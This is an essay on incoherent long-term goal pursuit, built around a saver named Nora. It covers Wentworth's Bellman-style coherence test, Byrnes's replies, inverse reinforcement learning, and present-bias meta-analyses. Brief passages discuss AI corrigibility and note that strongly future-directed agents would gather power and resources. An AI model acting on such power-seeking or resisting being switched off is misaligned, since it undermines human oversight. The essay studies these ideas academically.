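# Why People Pursue Long-Term Goals Incoherently: Culture, Present Feeling and the Ideal of the Coherent Agent

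## The question and the terms it needs

People set goals for the distant future and then often act in ways that do not serve them. Economists and psychologists study this as a problem of choice over time, philosophers ask when it is irrational, and some AI researchers study it for hints about how much a very capable machine might differ from people. The usual standard of comparison is an ideal agent that chooses every act by its effect on some distant outcome. People fall well short of this standard, and scholars disagree about why they do and whether anyone should want them to meet it.

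Suppose Nora rents a flat and resolves to save $500 a month for a deposit on a house. She spends the first month's $500 on a weekend away with friends and the second month's on a sofa. A year later her savings account is nearly empty, and she still says she wants the house.

Nora's bank statements would not show what went wrong. She may have picked up from her friends the idea that people of her age and income take weekends like that, and she may act on it even though it doesn't help her get anything she herself wants. Or the weekend may just have been more pleasant than making a bank transfer. Or she may have made a mistake by never working out how large a deposit she needs and assuming she will catch up later.

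One way to tell these apart is to ask what would help. If Nora gives in to pleasures, an automatic transfer on payday would probably help, and if she has the sums wrong, ten minutes with a calculator would. Neither would do much if she has taken over her friends' standard of living, because she would count the weekends as a necessity and budget around them. The house could also be the borrowed value. Perhaps everyone she knows calls rent a waste of money, and she resolved to buy without ever much wanting to. In that case her spending serves her ends, and her mistake was resolving to buy.

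Anna Salamon's *Humans are not automatically strategic* (2010) gives a reason to take the mistake explanation seriously, though it is the dullest of the three. An eight-year-old fails a calculus test because most possible answers are wrong, and no fear of success is needed to explain it. Salamon argues that most ways of pursuing a goal are ineffective too, and that people do not automatically ask what they are trying to achieve or how they would know if they had achieved it. They go through long training programmes "to make money" without first spending a few hours comparing salaries, or type with two fingers for hours every day without ever trying a typing course. Salamon gives examples but no measurements. Still, the argument implies that anyone who blames culture or pleasure for a failure has to show that ineffectiveness alone would not have caused it.

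### The exchange of April 2024

Two researchers discussed culture and pleasure together in a short exchange on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI. In *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, posted on 2 April 2024, John Wentworth asked what must be true of a system for it to count as pursuing a distant outcome. Most of the post concerns a formal test, but Wentworth also suggested how people come to fail it. Over a lifetime, people learn to value things as means to what they want, and they can also adopt such valuations directly from each other. For example, someone hears that broccoli is healthy and starts to think better of it.

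People can acquire bad valuations in the same way. Wentworth's "prime example" was memes, ideas that spread because people copy them from one another. Wentworth wrote that many potent memes amount to the message that spreading the word about something is very important. A person who absorbs that message will spread the word whether or not doing so has anything to do with their ultimate goals. Wentworth compared the process to a virus copying itself.

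Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for AI safety research, replied in the comments the same day. Byrnes wrote that memes are not the only reason people fail to pursue distant states of the world, because "something can be pleasant or unpleasant right now". Byrnes gave as another reason that people's values take shape inside a flawed picture of the world, and credited the point to Wentworth's own *The Pointers Problem* (2020). Byrnes also objected that the post seemed to leave nothing between an agent that coherently pursues a long-term goal and something as uninteresting as a rock. Bob might want to get out of debt eventually and also want always to act with honour and integrity. The second wish is a preference about how Bob acts, and no later state of the world would satisfy it.

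The disagreement was small. Byrnes granted in the same comment that Wentworth had never said memes were the only reason, and complained only that the post gave that impression. Calling something a prime example doesn't rule out others. Neither of them offered evidence about how often people go wrong in each way.

Still, the two explanations differ. In Wentworth's, a person's ultimate aims are intact, but the person has learned the wrong things about how to reach them. Someone who chooses a present pleasure need not have made that mistake. Nora may know exactly how many extra months she will have to rent because of the weekend, and go anyway.

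### Ends, means and stored judgments

A final end is something an agent wants for its own sake, where an agent is anything that chooses, whether a person, an animal or a machine. The phrase "for its own sake" comes from an old discussion in ethics. *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys that discussion, which is mostly about what is valuable in itself. The question about Nora is only what she wants in itself. Instrumental value is the worth of a thing or situation as a means to a final end. Money in a savings account has almost only instrumental value. A house is more mixed, since Nora might want it both as protection against landlords and because she likes the thought of living in it.

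A value function is a rule or stored table that rates each situation as a starting point for what comes later. A strong chess player has something like one, and can see that a position is good without playing out every continuation. Nora would have one too if she could say how much better placed she is with $10,000 saved than with $2,000. She need not have written it down, since a settled habit of finding some situations attractive and others worrying serves the same purpose. Coherence roughly means that these judgments agree well enough that together they could serve a single ranking of final outcomes, and Wentworth's formal test checks for that agreement.

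Agents keep such tables to save effort, since nobody can work out from scratch how every purchase will affect the rest of their life. But a wrong entry can go unnoticed, and as Wentworth points out, it does damage when the agent faces a choice that depends on it. If Nora has absorbed an absurdly high opinion of yachts, it won't harm her until somebody offers her one.

### Learning from others, and feeling something now

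Cultural transmission means acquiring goals, values, habits or beliefs from other people by imitation, teaching or talk. Researchers on cultural change use the idea in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) cites as typical Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd's definition of culture as information that can affect behaviour and that individuals get from others of their species through social learning. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2009) counts desires and values, along with skills and beliefs, among the things people can learn this way.

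The term covers much more than memes. Strict meme theory holds that cultural items copy themselves much as genes do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few researchers in the field other than meme theorists think such items are widespread. Wentworth's argument needs only the weaker claim that people adopt valuations from each other and that some of these valuations are bad for the people who adopt them.

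But "she got it from other people" explains very little by itself. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, whose definitions the same encyclopedia entry discusses, counts any learning that other people influence as social learning, and accepts that this includes almost all human learning. Even someone who explores alone does so among buildings, crops and tools that earlier people shaped. Nora learned from others what a mortgage is and how to keep a budget, and both help her save. So the explanation has to be more specific than "culture". She adopted a particular valuation from other people, and it does not serve her final ends. Even this assumes that her final ends are in some sense her own. If people can learn desires from each other as well as opinions about means, it may be hard to say which of Nora's aims were hers to begin with and which she took from others.

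Present hedonic experience is the pleasure or discomfort an agent feels at the moment of acting. It does not include pleasure the agent expects later. Discomfort matters as much as pleasure. For example, Nora may put off checking her savings balance because seeing it is unpleasant, and so never notice how far behind she is.

Present feeling does not always work against a long-term plan. Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, discusses someone who saves money now to buy a car in three months. Saving is unpleasant in some ways, but Byrnes thinks the saver usually also feels proud of the plan and tells friends about it or imagines telling them, and this pride feels good immediately. This is Byrnes's interpretation, not an experimental result. If it is right, people who save successfully and people who fail may both be following what feels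 good now, but different things feel good to them.

### Circles, dropped plans and changed goals

Writers on this subject use "incoherent" for at least three different things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

Preferences can form a circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of Jay, who can take one of three jobs. Job A is very stimulating but badly paid, job B is fairly stimulating and decently paid, and job C is dull but very well paid. Jay prefers A to B because the extra pay is too small to make up for the less stimulating work, and prefers B to C for the same kind of reason. But Jay prefers C to A, because the difference in pay between those two is large. These preferences stay the same from day to day, yet no ranking of the three jobs fits them.

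Such preferences can cost a person money. In another of the entry's examples, Alex has $100 and circular preferences over three types of computer. Alex makes three trades, paying a dollar each time for a type Alex prefers to the current one, and ends up with the original type and $97.

Whether trading in a circle is a mistake depends on what the person wants. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (Byrnes, 2021) discusses a stock example in which a restaurant customer repeatedly pays a cent to swap one pizza for another and keeps coming back to the same pizza. The customer is wasting money if they care which pizza they end up with, but gets what they paid for if they have no interest in pizza and enjoy making the waiter run to the kitchen and back.

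Circular preferences can also harm someone who never completes the circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dynamic choice describes the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man attached to an electric device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can go up one setting and be paid $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to go up one more. Yet he would much rather stay at 0 than finish at 1,000, where the pain is excruciating. Quinn thought most people resemble this man in some way, for instance in how they eat. Nora may resemble him too. No single weekend away would prevent her from buying a house, so she prefers to go each time, although she would rather take none of these trips than all of them.

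Dropping a plan is different, at least when nothing unforeseen has happened, and economists call it dynamic inconsistency. The same entry describes someone who consistently plans to save for retirement but, each time a chance to save comes near, prefers one more small indulgence first. This person's preference flips from the large later reward to the small early one as the early one gets close. Nora's account would be just as empty in this case as in Quinn's, but her answers would differ. If she is like Quinn's man, she will say on any day of the month that one more weekend away is worth it and that fifty would not be. If her preference flips, she will say on the 1st that she would rather save than go away on the 28th, and on the 27th that she would rather go.

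The condition that nothing unforeseen happens matters because if Nora stops saving after her employer cuts her hours, she has responded sensibly to news. In real life, it can be hard for an outsider to rule out smaller news, such as Nora learning that the job is more exhausting than she expected.

Goals can also change over the years. Suppose that at forty Nora wants to live on a boat and no longer wants a house. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets cases like this aside. If someone has changed so much that no large concern lasts throughout, inconsistent choices may be inevitable, and there is no standing aim for them to conflict with. Byrnes notes that people mostly regard such change as normal and often as good, though they are kinder about their own: "I was enculturated, you got indoctrinated, he got brainwashed". In the theory of idealised agents, such change is an anomaly. An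 agent that wants to cure cancer has a reason to keep wanting to until the job is done, because otherwise it might stop halfway. Nora at forty is incoherent by that standard, though she may have nothing to regret by her own. Evidence that people's goals drift over decades therefore does not show that they are bad at pursuing the goals they have.

### What "should be coherent" means

"Agents should be coherent" can be advice or a forecast. As advice, it means that agents ought to be coherent, perhaps because incoherent agents do worse by their own standards, as Alex does with the computers. As a forecast, it means that capable agents will turn out coherent, with "should" used as in "the parcel should arrive on Tuesday".

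Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs an argument about AI that begins with advice: an agent is best off being consistent, whatever it cares about. The argument concludes with a forecast that advanced AI will tend to be goal-directed, meaning that it will consistently do whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, had argued against that inference, and Grace wrote to defend a version of it.

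The advice is also less simple than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* separates whether someone ought to have an attitude from whether that attitude fits with their other attitudes. In the same encyclopedia's entry on structural rationality, Kiesewetter and Worsnip give the example of a man who believes that he is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that he has overcooked the eggs. He has to give up at least one of these beliefs, but the inconsistency alone does not determine which. Nora could likewise satisfy the demand for coherence equally well by saving the money or by admitting that she prefers weekends away to a house.

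The forecast needs something that pushes agents towards coherence, and *Agency and Coherence* argues that selection does this. Among things that copy themselves, those with coherent reflexes never undo their own progress, so they reach favourable situations more reliably and leave more copies. Once they are common, the incoherent ones also face rivals with an incentive to exploit them. Salamon, writing about people, says that no evolutionary or cultural force has been strong enough to hold them to the narrow range of behaviour that would achieve their goals. Both claims can be true, because selection may favour coherence and still have left humans with rather little of it. The pressure on a machine, which has its own designers and competitors, could be much stronger or much weaker than the pressure on Nora.

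## A test for coherent pursuit of a distant outcome

Wentworth's test in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* comes from a programming technique called caching. In the Fibonacci sequence, each number is the sum of the two before it. A program that works out every number from scratch soon becomes very slow because it keeps repeating the same additions, so programmers make it store each answer in a cache the first time. If the cache is damaged and three neighbouring entries read 3, 5 and 11, we can tell that something is wrong without looking at the rest of the cache, because 3 and 5 make 8.

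An agent with a distant aim can keep a cache too. In Wentworth's example, a player starts with a whole number between 0 and 99 and has ten turns to change it. On each turn the player picks one of four operations, such as adding 2 or subtracting 1, and the score depends only on the final number. There are just over a million ways to play the ten turns, but the player can keep a table of about 1,100 entries, one value for each number at each stage of the game, and fill it in backwards from the end. If the score equals the final number, then holding 97 with one turn left is worth 99, because the player can add 2. The values with two turns left follow from those with one turn left, and so on.

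Neighbouring entries in this table must be consistent with each other, much like those in the Fibonacci cache. From 23, the four operations lead to 22, 23, 25 and 70. So the table's value for holding 23 after five turns must equal the highest of its values for holding those four numbers after six turns.

### The condition in symbols

Let x be the agent's present situation and t the time, and let x′ be any situation the agent can reach from x in one step. V(x, t) is the value the agent has stored for being in situation x at time t. The table is coherent if, at every time t before the final time T,

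V(x, t) = max V(x′, t + 1)

where "max" means the highest value among all the situations x′. This is a simple form of the Bellman equation. In words, a situation is worth exactly as much as the best situation the agent can get to next. It can't be worth more, because the agent has no way of getting anything better, and it can't be worth less, because the agent could always take that best step.

The agent's final end comes in only at the last moment:

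V(x, T) = u(x)

Here u(x) is how much the agent wants to finish in situation x. The first equation does not contain u, so it is the same for an agent who wants a house, a boat or an empty flat. The numbers in these agents' tables will differ, but how the numbers must relate to each other depends only on which situations lead to which. An observer can therefore check a table for coherence without knowing what the agent ultimately wants.

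If every entry passes and the last column matches the agent's final ends, the agent can always move to the next situation with the highest stored value and still finish with the best result available, without planning the whole route. The entries for the last step before the end are right because they come directly from u. The entries before those are right because they come from entries that are already right, and so on back to the beginning.

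### One wrong entry

Nora's problem makes a small enough table to write out in full. She either saves or spends. Saving leads to a house, which is worth 10 to her, and spending leads to no house, which is worth 4. Now suppose something overwrites the value of "having spent" with 12. (Other people's ideas are one thing that could do this.)

| Situation | Correct value | Value after the overwriting |
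|---|---|---|
| At the end, with a house | 10 | 10 |
| At the end, without a house | 4 | 4 |
| Having saved | 10 | 10 |
| Having spent | 4 | 12 |
| At the start | 10 | 10 |

With the correct table, Nora compares 10 with 4 and saves. With the damaged table, she compares 10 with 12, spends, and ends with 4. She still wants the house more, and the damaged table records that correctly. Her mistake is in a single entry, for an intermediate stage.

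The entry for "having spent" fails the check. That situation leads only to "without a house", so the two entries should be equal, but they are 12 and 4. The entry for the start now fails too, although it hasn't changed, because the best next situation is listed as worth 12. If Nora updates the start entry to match, it will pass, but she will think she is better off than she is, and the entry for "having spent" will still fail.

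A failed check shows that two entries disagree, but not which one is wrong. Perhaps Nora doesn't mind renting, and being without a house really is worth 12 to her. Correcting the last column then makes the whole table coherent, and spending comes out as the better choice. Because the check only compares entries with each other, it also can't detect a final end that Nora took over from her friends. Her table can be perfectly coherent even if they talked her into wanting a house for its own sake.

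Wentworth goes a little too far in claiming that a system whose stored values fail the conditions doesn't maximise any utility function over end states. Suppose the overwritten value had been 7 instead of 12. The check would still fail, but Nora would save and get her house, because 10 is more than 7. Even with the 12, she acts exactly as a contented renter with a flawless table would, so an observer couldn't tell her one bad choice from a different goal.

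### Circles in what an agent does

Wentworth therefore also gives a version that doesn't assume the agent has a table. This version tests whether any coherent table would fit the agent's policy, the rule that determines what the agent does in each situation.

Take an agent that has one snack at time 1 and can either keep it or swap it. If it starts with a cookie, it always swaps the cookie for a carrot. If it starts with a carrot, it always swaps that for a pizza, and if it starts with a pizza, it always swaps that for a cookie. Suppose first that an agent with two equally good options picks between them at random. This agent never picks at random, so it has no ties, and each choice tells us which snack it values more at time 2:

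V(carrot, 2) > V(cookie, 2)

V(pizza, 2) > V(carrot, 2)

V(cookie, 2) > V(pizza, 2)

Together these make the cookie worth more than the pizza, the pizza worth more than the carrot, and the carrot worth more than the cookie. The cookie would then have to be worth more than itself, and no table can satisfy that.

The agent might instead settle ties by habit. Then each ">" becomes "≥", and the only way to satisfy all three lines is to give the snacks equal value. This removes the contradiction, but it means the agent does not care which snack it has. If enough such circles link enough different things, the agent cannot care about any outcome.

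*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, which Wentworth published with David Lorell in August 2024, makes this precise. Suppose an agent can move to either of two situations at some moment, and it picks the first from one starting point but the second from another. If both choices are optimal, the two situations must be equally valuable, and so must the final outcomes the agent reaches from them. Each reversal like this adds one equality between final outcomes. If the equalities link all the outcomes, the policy is optimal only for an agent that values them all the same. Otherwise, the groups of equally valued outcomes can always be ranked in some order that fits the policy. The proof doesn't depend on costly trades like Alex's.

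The simplest policy that fails the test is to always stay put when the agent could move from any situation to any other at every step. Wherever the agent starts, it passes up every other outcome, so each outcome would have to be the single best one, which is impossible. A rock also stays where it is, but it passes the test because it has only one possible move from each situation, so its choices can't conflict.

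An observer therefore needs to know what a person would do in other circumstances before calling them incoherent. The three snack choices are what the agent would do from three different starting points, and on any given day it has only one of them. Seeing it swap a cookie for a carrot once would not show whether its choices form a circle. To run the test on Nora, an observer would have to know what she would have done with a different bank balance or different friends.

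### Payoffs along the way

So far only the end has counted. Suppose the agent also gets something at each step, such as enjoyment, and write u(t, x, a) for the payoff from taking action a in situation x at time t. The condition becomes

V(x, t) = max [u(t, x, a) + V(x′, t + 1)]

where the agent now looks for the best action, and x′ is the situation that the action leads to. This small change removes nearly all of the test's force. Pick any table whatever, including a badly damaged one, and set the payoffs to

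u(t, x, a) = V(x, t) − V(x′, t + 1)

Substituting this into the brackets cancels V(x′, t + 1) and leaves V(x, t) for every action. The maximum is therefore V(x, t), as the condition requires. So every table is correct for some set of payoffs along the way. Wentworth gave this argument in reply to a reader's question, though with the sign of the formula reversed.

For example, if we raise the entry for the start in Nora's damaged table to 12, the step from "having spent" to "without a house" must give 12 − 4 = 8 points, and the step from the start to "having saved" must give 12 − 10 = 2. Both routes then add up to 12, so Nora has no reason to prefer either. If we remove the 2 points for saving, she definitely prefers spending. The table then fits a woman who wants a house, gets 8 points of enjoyment from a weekend away, and has decided that the weekend is worth it. The figure of 12 that looked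 like a false belief about how to get what she wants could equally be a correct estimate that includes the enjoyment.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, have similar results for more realistic settings. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, for a fixed way of behaving, every value function, however strange, matches exactly one assignment of payoffs to situations.

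In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) let the behaviour vary too. Their agent usually takes the better actions but sometimes tries every other action. They proved that for any such pattern of behaviour and any value function, exactly one set of payoffs produces both. Their formula uses the same difference between the current value and the next value, but accounts for chance and discounting. It also includes a term that lowers the payoff of actions the agent rarely takes, which has the same effect as taking away Nora's 2 points for saving.

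One of the value functions they allow gives every situation the same value, so an agent with that function has no reason to look ahead. Even behaviour that looks like patient planning therefore fits some agent that cares only about immediate rewards. Cao and colleagues describe the basic difficulty as separating immediate rewards from future ones, and Nora's friends have the same difficulty when they try to work out why she went away for the weekend.

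They also found a partial solution. An observer can recover the payoffs up to a constant by seeing the agent pursue them in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different rates of discounting the future. For Nora, it would help to compare what she does when a weekend away means giving up the house with what she does when it doesn't. But the proof assumes that she acts on the same payoffs both times and, apart from the random element, acts on them optimally. Both assumptions are often doubtful for people.

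### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah had made a broader version of this point in 2018. For any agent, we can list what it would do after every possible history, then define a utility function that gives 1 point for each of those actions and 0 for any other. The agent maximises this function perfectly. One of Shah's examples was a robot that only twitches. It maximises a utility function that rewards twitching, but few people would say it has a goal.

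*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces Shah's argument to two premises: all behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximising some utility function doesn't make behaviour goal-directed. The argument is hard to dispute, and it means that we learn nothing about Nora from being told she maximises a utility function unless we also know what the function is allowed to depend on.

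Wentworth accepts that and restricts the function to final outcomes. The 2024 follow-up compares payoffs to electric charges. Any electric field is possible with charges in the right places, but only certain fields can occur in a vacuum, where there are no charges. Similarly, any behaviour could be optimal for an agent that gets a payoff at every step, but much behaviour could not be optimal for an agent that acts only for the sake of a distant outcome.

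Grace answers Shah differently, arguing that an agent isn't coherent just because an observer can make up a utility function for it, since coherence also depends on what the agent wants and believes. This seems right about people. If Nora says she wants the house and would be upset to hear that she will never have one, a utility function that rewards her for going away each weekend doesn't describe her aims. But Grace's answer shifts the question from Nora's behaviour to her mind, and Wentworth's test was attractive partly because it could rely on behaviour alone.

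### Between an optimiser and a rock

Byrnes uses the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt and also to act with honour, to object to the restriction to final outcomes. Byrnes had worked out this objection earlier in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*. Someone with preferences about future states chooses between two courses of action by how the world will be after the action is over, typically long after. Other preferences, such as Bob's about his own conduct, can depend on anything, including what happens during the action.

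Preferences purely about future states can concern more than one date. In a later exchange under *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes gave the example of someone who cares about the state of the universe in both the year 3000 and the year 4000. The period of the action itself must play little part in the decision.

Bob's honour can make him fail Wentworth's test. Suppose Bob can finish the year out of debt with $5,000 left over if he cheats a lender, or out of debt with nothing if he doesn't. He refuses to cheat. In another year he could finish in either position without cheating anyone, and he takes the $5,000. If the final outcomes are just "out of debt with $5,000" and "out of debt with nothing", Bob has chosen each over the other. Under the test, the only possible conclusion is that he doesn't care about the $5,000, even though he does care about it and isn't confused.

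Byrnes's post originally asked whether an AI could be corrigible, meaning that it would let people switch it off or change its goals, and still be good at getting things done. Byrnes sketched an AI that would score each plan on how well it fits the idea "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and how well it fits the idea "the humans will remain in control", and then combine the two scores. Only the first idea is about a future state. A plan that takes control away from people and hands it back much later would leave them in control at the end, but they would not have remained in control. Ordinary human ideas are often like the second one. In Byrnes's example, going to a football game includes what one does on the way and what happens during the match, as well as how things stand afterwards.

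Byrnes concluded that caring about future states is not all-or-nothing, noting that people have both kinds of preference and have still invented rocket engines. Byrnes admits that an agent that cares only about future paperclips will make more of them than one that also cares about something else. Similarly, a man who cared only about being out of debt would probably get there before Bob.

The difference between the two kinds of agent is a matter of degree. Replying to a reader, Byrnes compared an agent that acts on preferences about the world in ten years with one whose preferences are about the world in five seconds. The first would look strongly goal-directed even to someone who didn't know what it wanted, for example because it would gather power and resources. The second would look much less goal-directed, and an agent that cared only about what it was doing right now wouldn't look goal-directed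 at all.

Another critic asked Byrnes to express "the humans remain in control" in mathematics, at least for a toy world. Byrnes replied that nobody knows how to do this, but that human brains obviously use such ideas. His reply is a fair defence of the claim that people have preferences about conduct. But it also means that we have no counterpart of the Bellman equation for those preferences, and so no comparable way to check whether Bob is being honourable coherently.

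### Records of past conduct

One reader of Byrnes's post doubted the distinction because future states contain records of the past. If a logbook recorded every event as it happened, a preference about how one acts would also be a preference about what the logbook contains at the end. In Bob's case, he and the lender will both remember what he did. "Out of debt with $5,000 after cheating someone" and "out of debt with $5,000, honestly earned" are therefore different final outcomes, and if the table lists them separately, Bob no longer contradicts himself.

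By this reasoning Bob passes the test, but so would nearly everyone else. A commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that if no situation can ever recur, and only one path leads to each situation, then every policy passes. We can see this by giving each final outcome a score of minus the number of times the agent would have had to depart from its policy to get there. Following the policy from any point adds no further departures, and anything else adds at least one, so the policy always leads to the best score still available. The commenter's example was a language model, with the text so far as the situation. Each added word makes a new situation that can be reached in only one way, so any language model counts as coherent, which the commenter found unsatisfying. A person with a complete memory would also pass, whatever they did.

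Byrnes answered the logbook objection by considering two extreme cases. If the agent can tamper with the logbook and cares about what it contains, it will tamper with it, which looks like pursuing a future state. If nobody can tamper with the logbook, Byrnes thinks it no longer helps to say that the agent cares about the future, because the agent cares about what happens and only uses the logbook to keep track. The reader had already granted that the real world has too many records for anyone to alter them all consistently and in secret.

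The first case suggests asking Bob whether he would cheat the lender if he could afterwards make everyone, including himself, forget it. If he would, he wants a future in which nobody thinks he cheated, and if he refuses, he wants not to cheat. Byrnes also admits that some ranking of final states could in principle reproduce any such preference, because the laws of physics can run backwards and so a complete description of the final state fixes the whole history. But for an everyday preference such as telling the truth now, that ranking would be over the positions of atoms and far too complicated for anyone to write down. This seems a good enough answer for the study of people, but someone still has to decide how finely to describe outcomes before the test can begin, and the Bellman equation doesn't help with that.

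### Chance and approximation

Wentworth's original post does not cover chance, and on approximation he remarks only that the arguments should intuitively carry over to nearly coherent agents. The 2024 follow-up covers part of what is missing.

Some kinds of chance are easy to include. If saving leads to a house nine times out of ten, the value of having saved becomes an average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Uncertainty about the agent's current situation is much harder to include. If Nora doesn't know whether her employer is about to let her go, what she should do depends on what she has learned so far as well as on her circumstances, and it may be worth acting just to find out more. The follow-up concedes that the proof fails completely under this kind of uncertainty, because a table of values for situations no longer makes sense. Most decisions about the distant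 future involve uncertainty of this kind.

Approximation causes less trouble. Suppose an agent's choices are never worse than the best available by more than some small amount. If it chooses one outcome over another and elsewhere does the reverse, the values of the two outcomes can differ by at most that amount. Across a chain of ten such reversals, the first and last outcomes can differ by up to ten times as much. Someone who goes back and forth over small purchases may therefore still care a great deal about whether they ever own a house.

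## Reversals in people's choices over time, and how much is error

Saving one month's $500 or spending it on a weekend away could each be the right choice for Nora, depending on how much she would enjoy the weekend, so a single weekend away is poor evidence that she pursues the house incoherently. A change of mind is better evidence, because if she prefers to save on the 1st but prefers the weekend by the 27th, no fixed amount of enjoyment makes both preferences right.

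Economists have measured such reversals for decades, mostly by offering people money or chores on different dates. People could seem fickle because they calculate badly, doubt that the later reward will come, or imagine the future wrongly, so a reversal alone isn't evidence of the influence of culture or pleasure.

### Discounting that never reverses a plan

People discount the future when they give a payoff less weight the later it comes. Exponential discounting reduces that weight by the same proportion for each period of waiting. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9 (δ = 0.9), a payoff worth 100 today counts as 90 if it comes in one year, 81 in two and about 73 in three.

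The economist Robert Strotz showed in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) that someone who discounts this way never drops a plan merely because time has passed. Take a small reward x that comes at time t and a larger reward y that comes later by a further wait of τ. The person compares

δ^t · u(x) with δ^(t+τ) · u(y)

Dividing both values by δ^t leaves u(x) and δ^τ · u(y), so the comparison doesn't depend on t, the delay before the first reward. Only t changes as the day approaches, so waiting can't change which reward is preferred. Any other discounting rule that depends only on how far away a payoff is will produce a reversal for some pair of rewards.

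An exponential discounter can still be very impatient. In an encyclopedia entry, Cheung (2024) contrasts two consistent choosers, one who prefers the smaller, sooner reward at every date and one who prefers the larger, later reward at every date.

Nora could be either of them. As before, a house is worth 10 to her and no house is worth 4. Suppose a weekend away gives her 5 points of pleasure at once, and the house, or the lack of one, comes a year later. With δ = 0.9, saving is worth 9 and spending is worth 5 + 3.6 = 8.6, so she saves. A year earlier, the values are 8.1 and 7.74, so she would have planned to save. With δ = 0.8, saving is worth 8 and spending 8.2, so she spends and never owns a house, but she would have planned to spend a year earlier too. Her plan matches her choice in both cases, so plain impatience can't explain people who resolve to save and then don't.

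### Extra weight on the present

David Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) made popular a small change to this model, which Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had used in 1968. It keeps δ and adds a second factor, β, which applies to everything that isn't immediate:

U = u(x₀) + β[δu(x₁) + δ²u(x₂) + δ³u(x₃) + …]

Here x₀ is what the person gets now, x₁ is what they get one period from now, and so on. If β is 1, this is exponential discounting again. If β is less than 1, the person has a present bias, and economists call the model quasi-hyperbolic.

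Let Nora have β = 0.7 and δ = 1, so that she treats all future dates alike and only the present is special.

| When she decides | Saving | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| In advance | 0.7 × 10 = 7.0 | 0.7 × (5 + 4) = 6.3 |
| At the moment | 0.7 × 10 = 7.0 | 5 + 0.7 × 4 = 7.8 |

In advance, Nora prefers to save because the pleasure of the weekend is still in the future, so β reduces its weight along with everything else's. On the day, the pleasure counts in full and she prefers to spend. Only the date has changed, and she has no false beliefs about the house or the weekend.

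A reversal requires two options that are close in value as well as a low β. In advance, Nora plans to save whenever the pleasure of the weekend is below 6, the difference in value between having a house and not having one. On the day, she spends whenever the pleasure is above 6 × β. With β = 0.7, she breaks her resolution for any weekend worth between 4.2 and 6. Below that range she saves as planned, and above it she had already planned to spend. If the weekend is worth exactly 5, she reverses only if her β is below about 0.83, so the size of β in real people matters a good deal.

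### Asking people twice

A direct way to detect a reversal is to give someone the same choice in advance and again on the day. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) did this in *Working over Time* by asking participants to split tedious tasks between two dates a week apart. The tasks were transcribing blurred Greek letters and playing parts of a Tetris-like game. The exchange rate varied, so putting off one task could mean doing more or less than one later. Participants made these decisions in advance and again when the first working date arrived, and a random draw determined which decision counted.

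The same researchers also had people divide money between dates in a companion study. They estimated β at about 0.97 for money and about 0.89 for work, so people kept almost exactly to their plans for money but put off some of the work when the day came. Those who put off more work were also more willing to bind themselves to their earlier decisions. This suggests that the reversals were not only noise, since someone who answers at random has no particular reason to want to be bound.

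Money and work differ partly because people don't have to spend money on the day they get it. Someone who receives $20 today may spend it on lunch next week, but someone who transcribes Greek letters is bored while doing it. Money experiments may therefore measure how people manage their cash rather than how much they care about the present.

### What the averages say

*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) combined 220 estimates of β from 28 articles. In all of them, participants divided a budget between a sooner and a later date and earned interest on whatever they left for later. By varying the dates and the interest, researchers can use one set of answers to estimate β, δ and how quickly extra money loses its appeal.

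About 77% of the estimates were below 1, but their average depends on the method. It is 0.99 when more precise estimates get more weight, and 0.95 when the method also allows for real differences between studies. Imai and colleagues treat 0.95 as their tentative best guess. By the second method, the average for money was 0.98, which is close enough to 1 to be consistent with no bias. The average for effort was 0.88, but that figure comes from only 24 estimates in nine studies.

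Researchers who expect to find present bias may also leave results that don't show it unpublished. If they do, small, imprecise studies will report more bias than large ones, because the imprecise results that contradicted expectations are missing. Imai and colleagues found a modest pattern of this kind, which was stronger for effort than for money. The simplest correction raises β for effort to 0.99, which would mean almost no present bias. Two other corrections gave 0.90 and 0.93, and Imai and colleagues settled on that range. The methods disagree by about as much as the size of the effect, so the estimate for effort is less certain than it first appears.

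*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) is larger and newer, combining 86 studies and covering more kinds of reward. Its estimate of β for money is 0.938 (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) after correcting for selective reporting. For rewards other than money, the estimate is 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857), with no sign of selective reporting. People showed more present bias for effort than for money, but less than for rewards they consume directly.

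The newest of these analyses, a bachelor's thesis from Charles University in Prague titled *Present Bias in Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (2026), covers 1,050 estimates from 130 studies. The uncorrected average was 0.919, and correcting for selective reporting raised it to between 0.95 and 0.99. Unlike Cheung and colleagues' analysis, the thesis found signs of selective reporting mainly in field studies and studies of real effort. The analyses agree that people are somewhat present-biased on average and that the bias for money is small, but they disagree on how much of the remaining bias better data will confirm.

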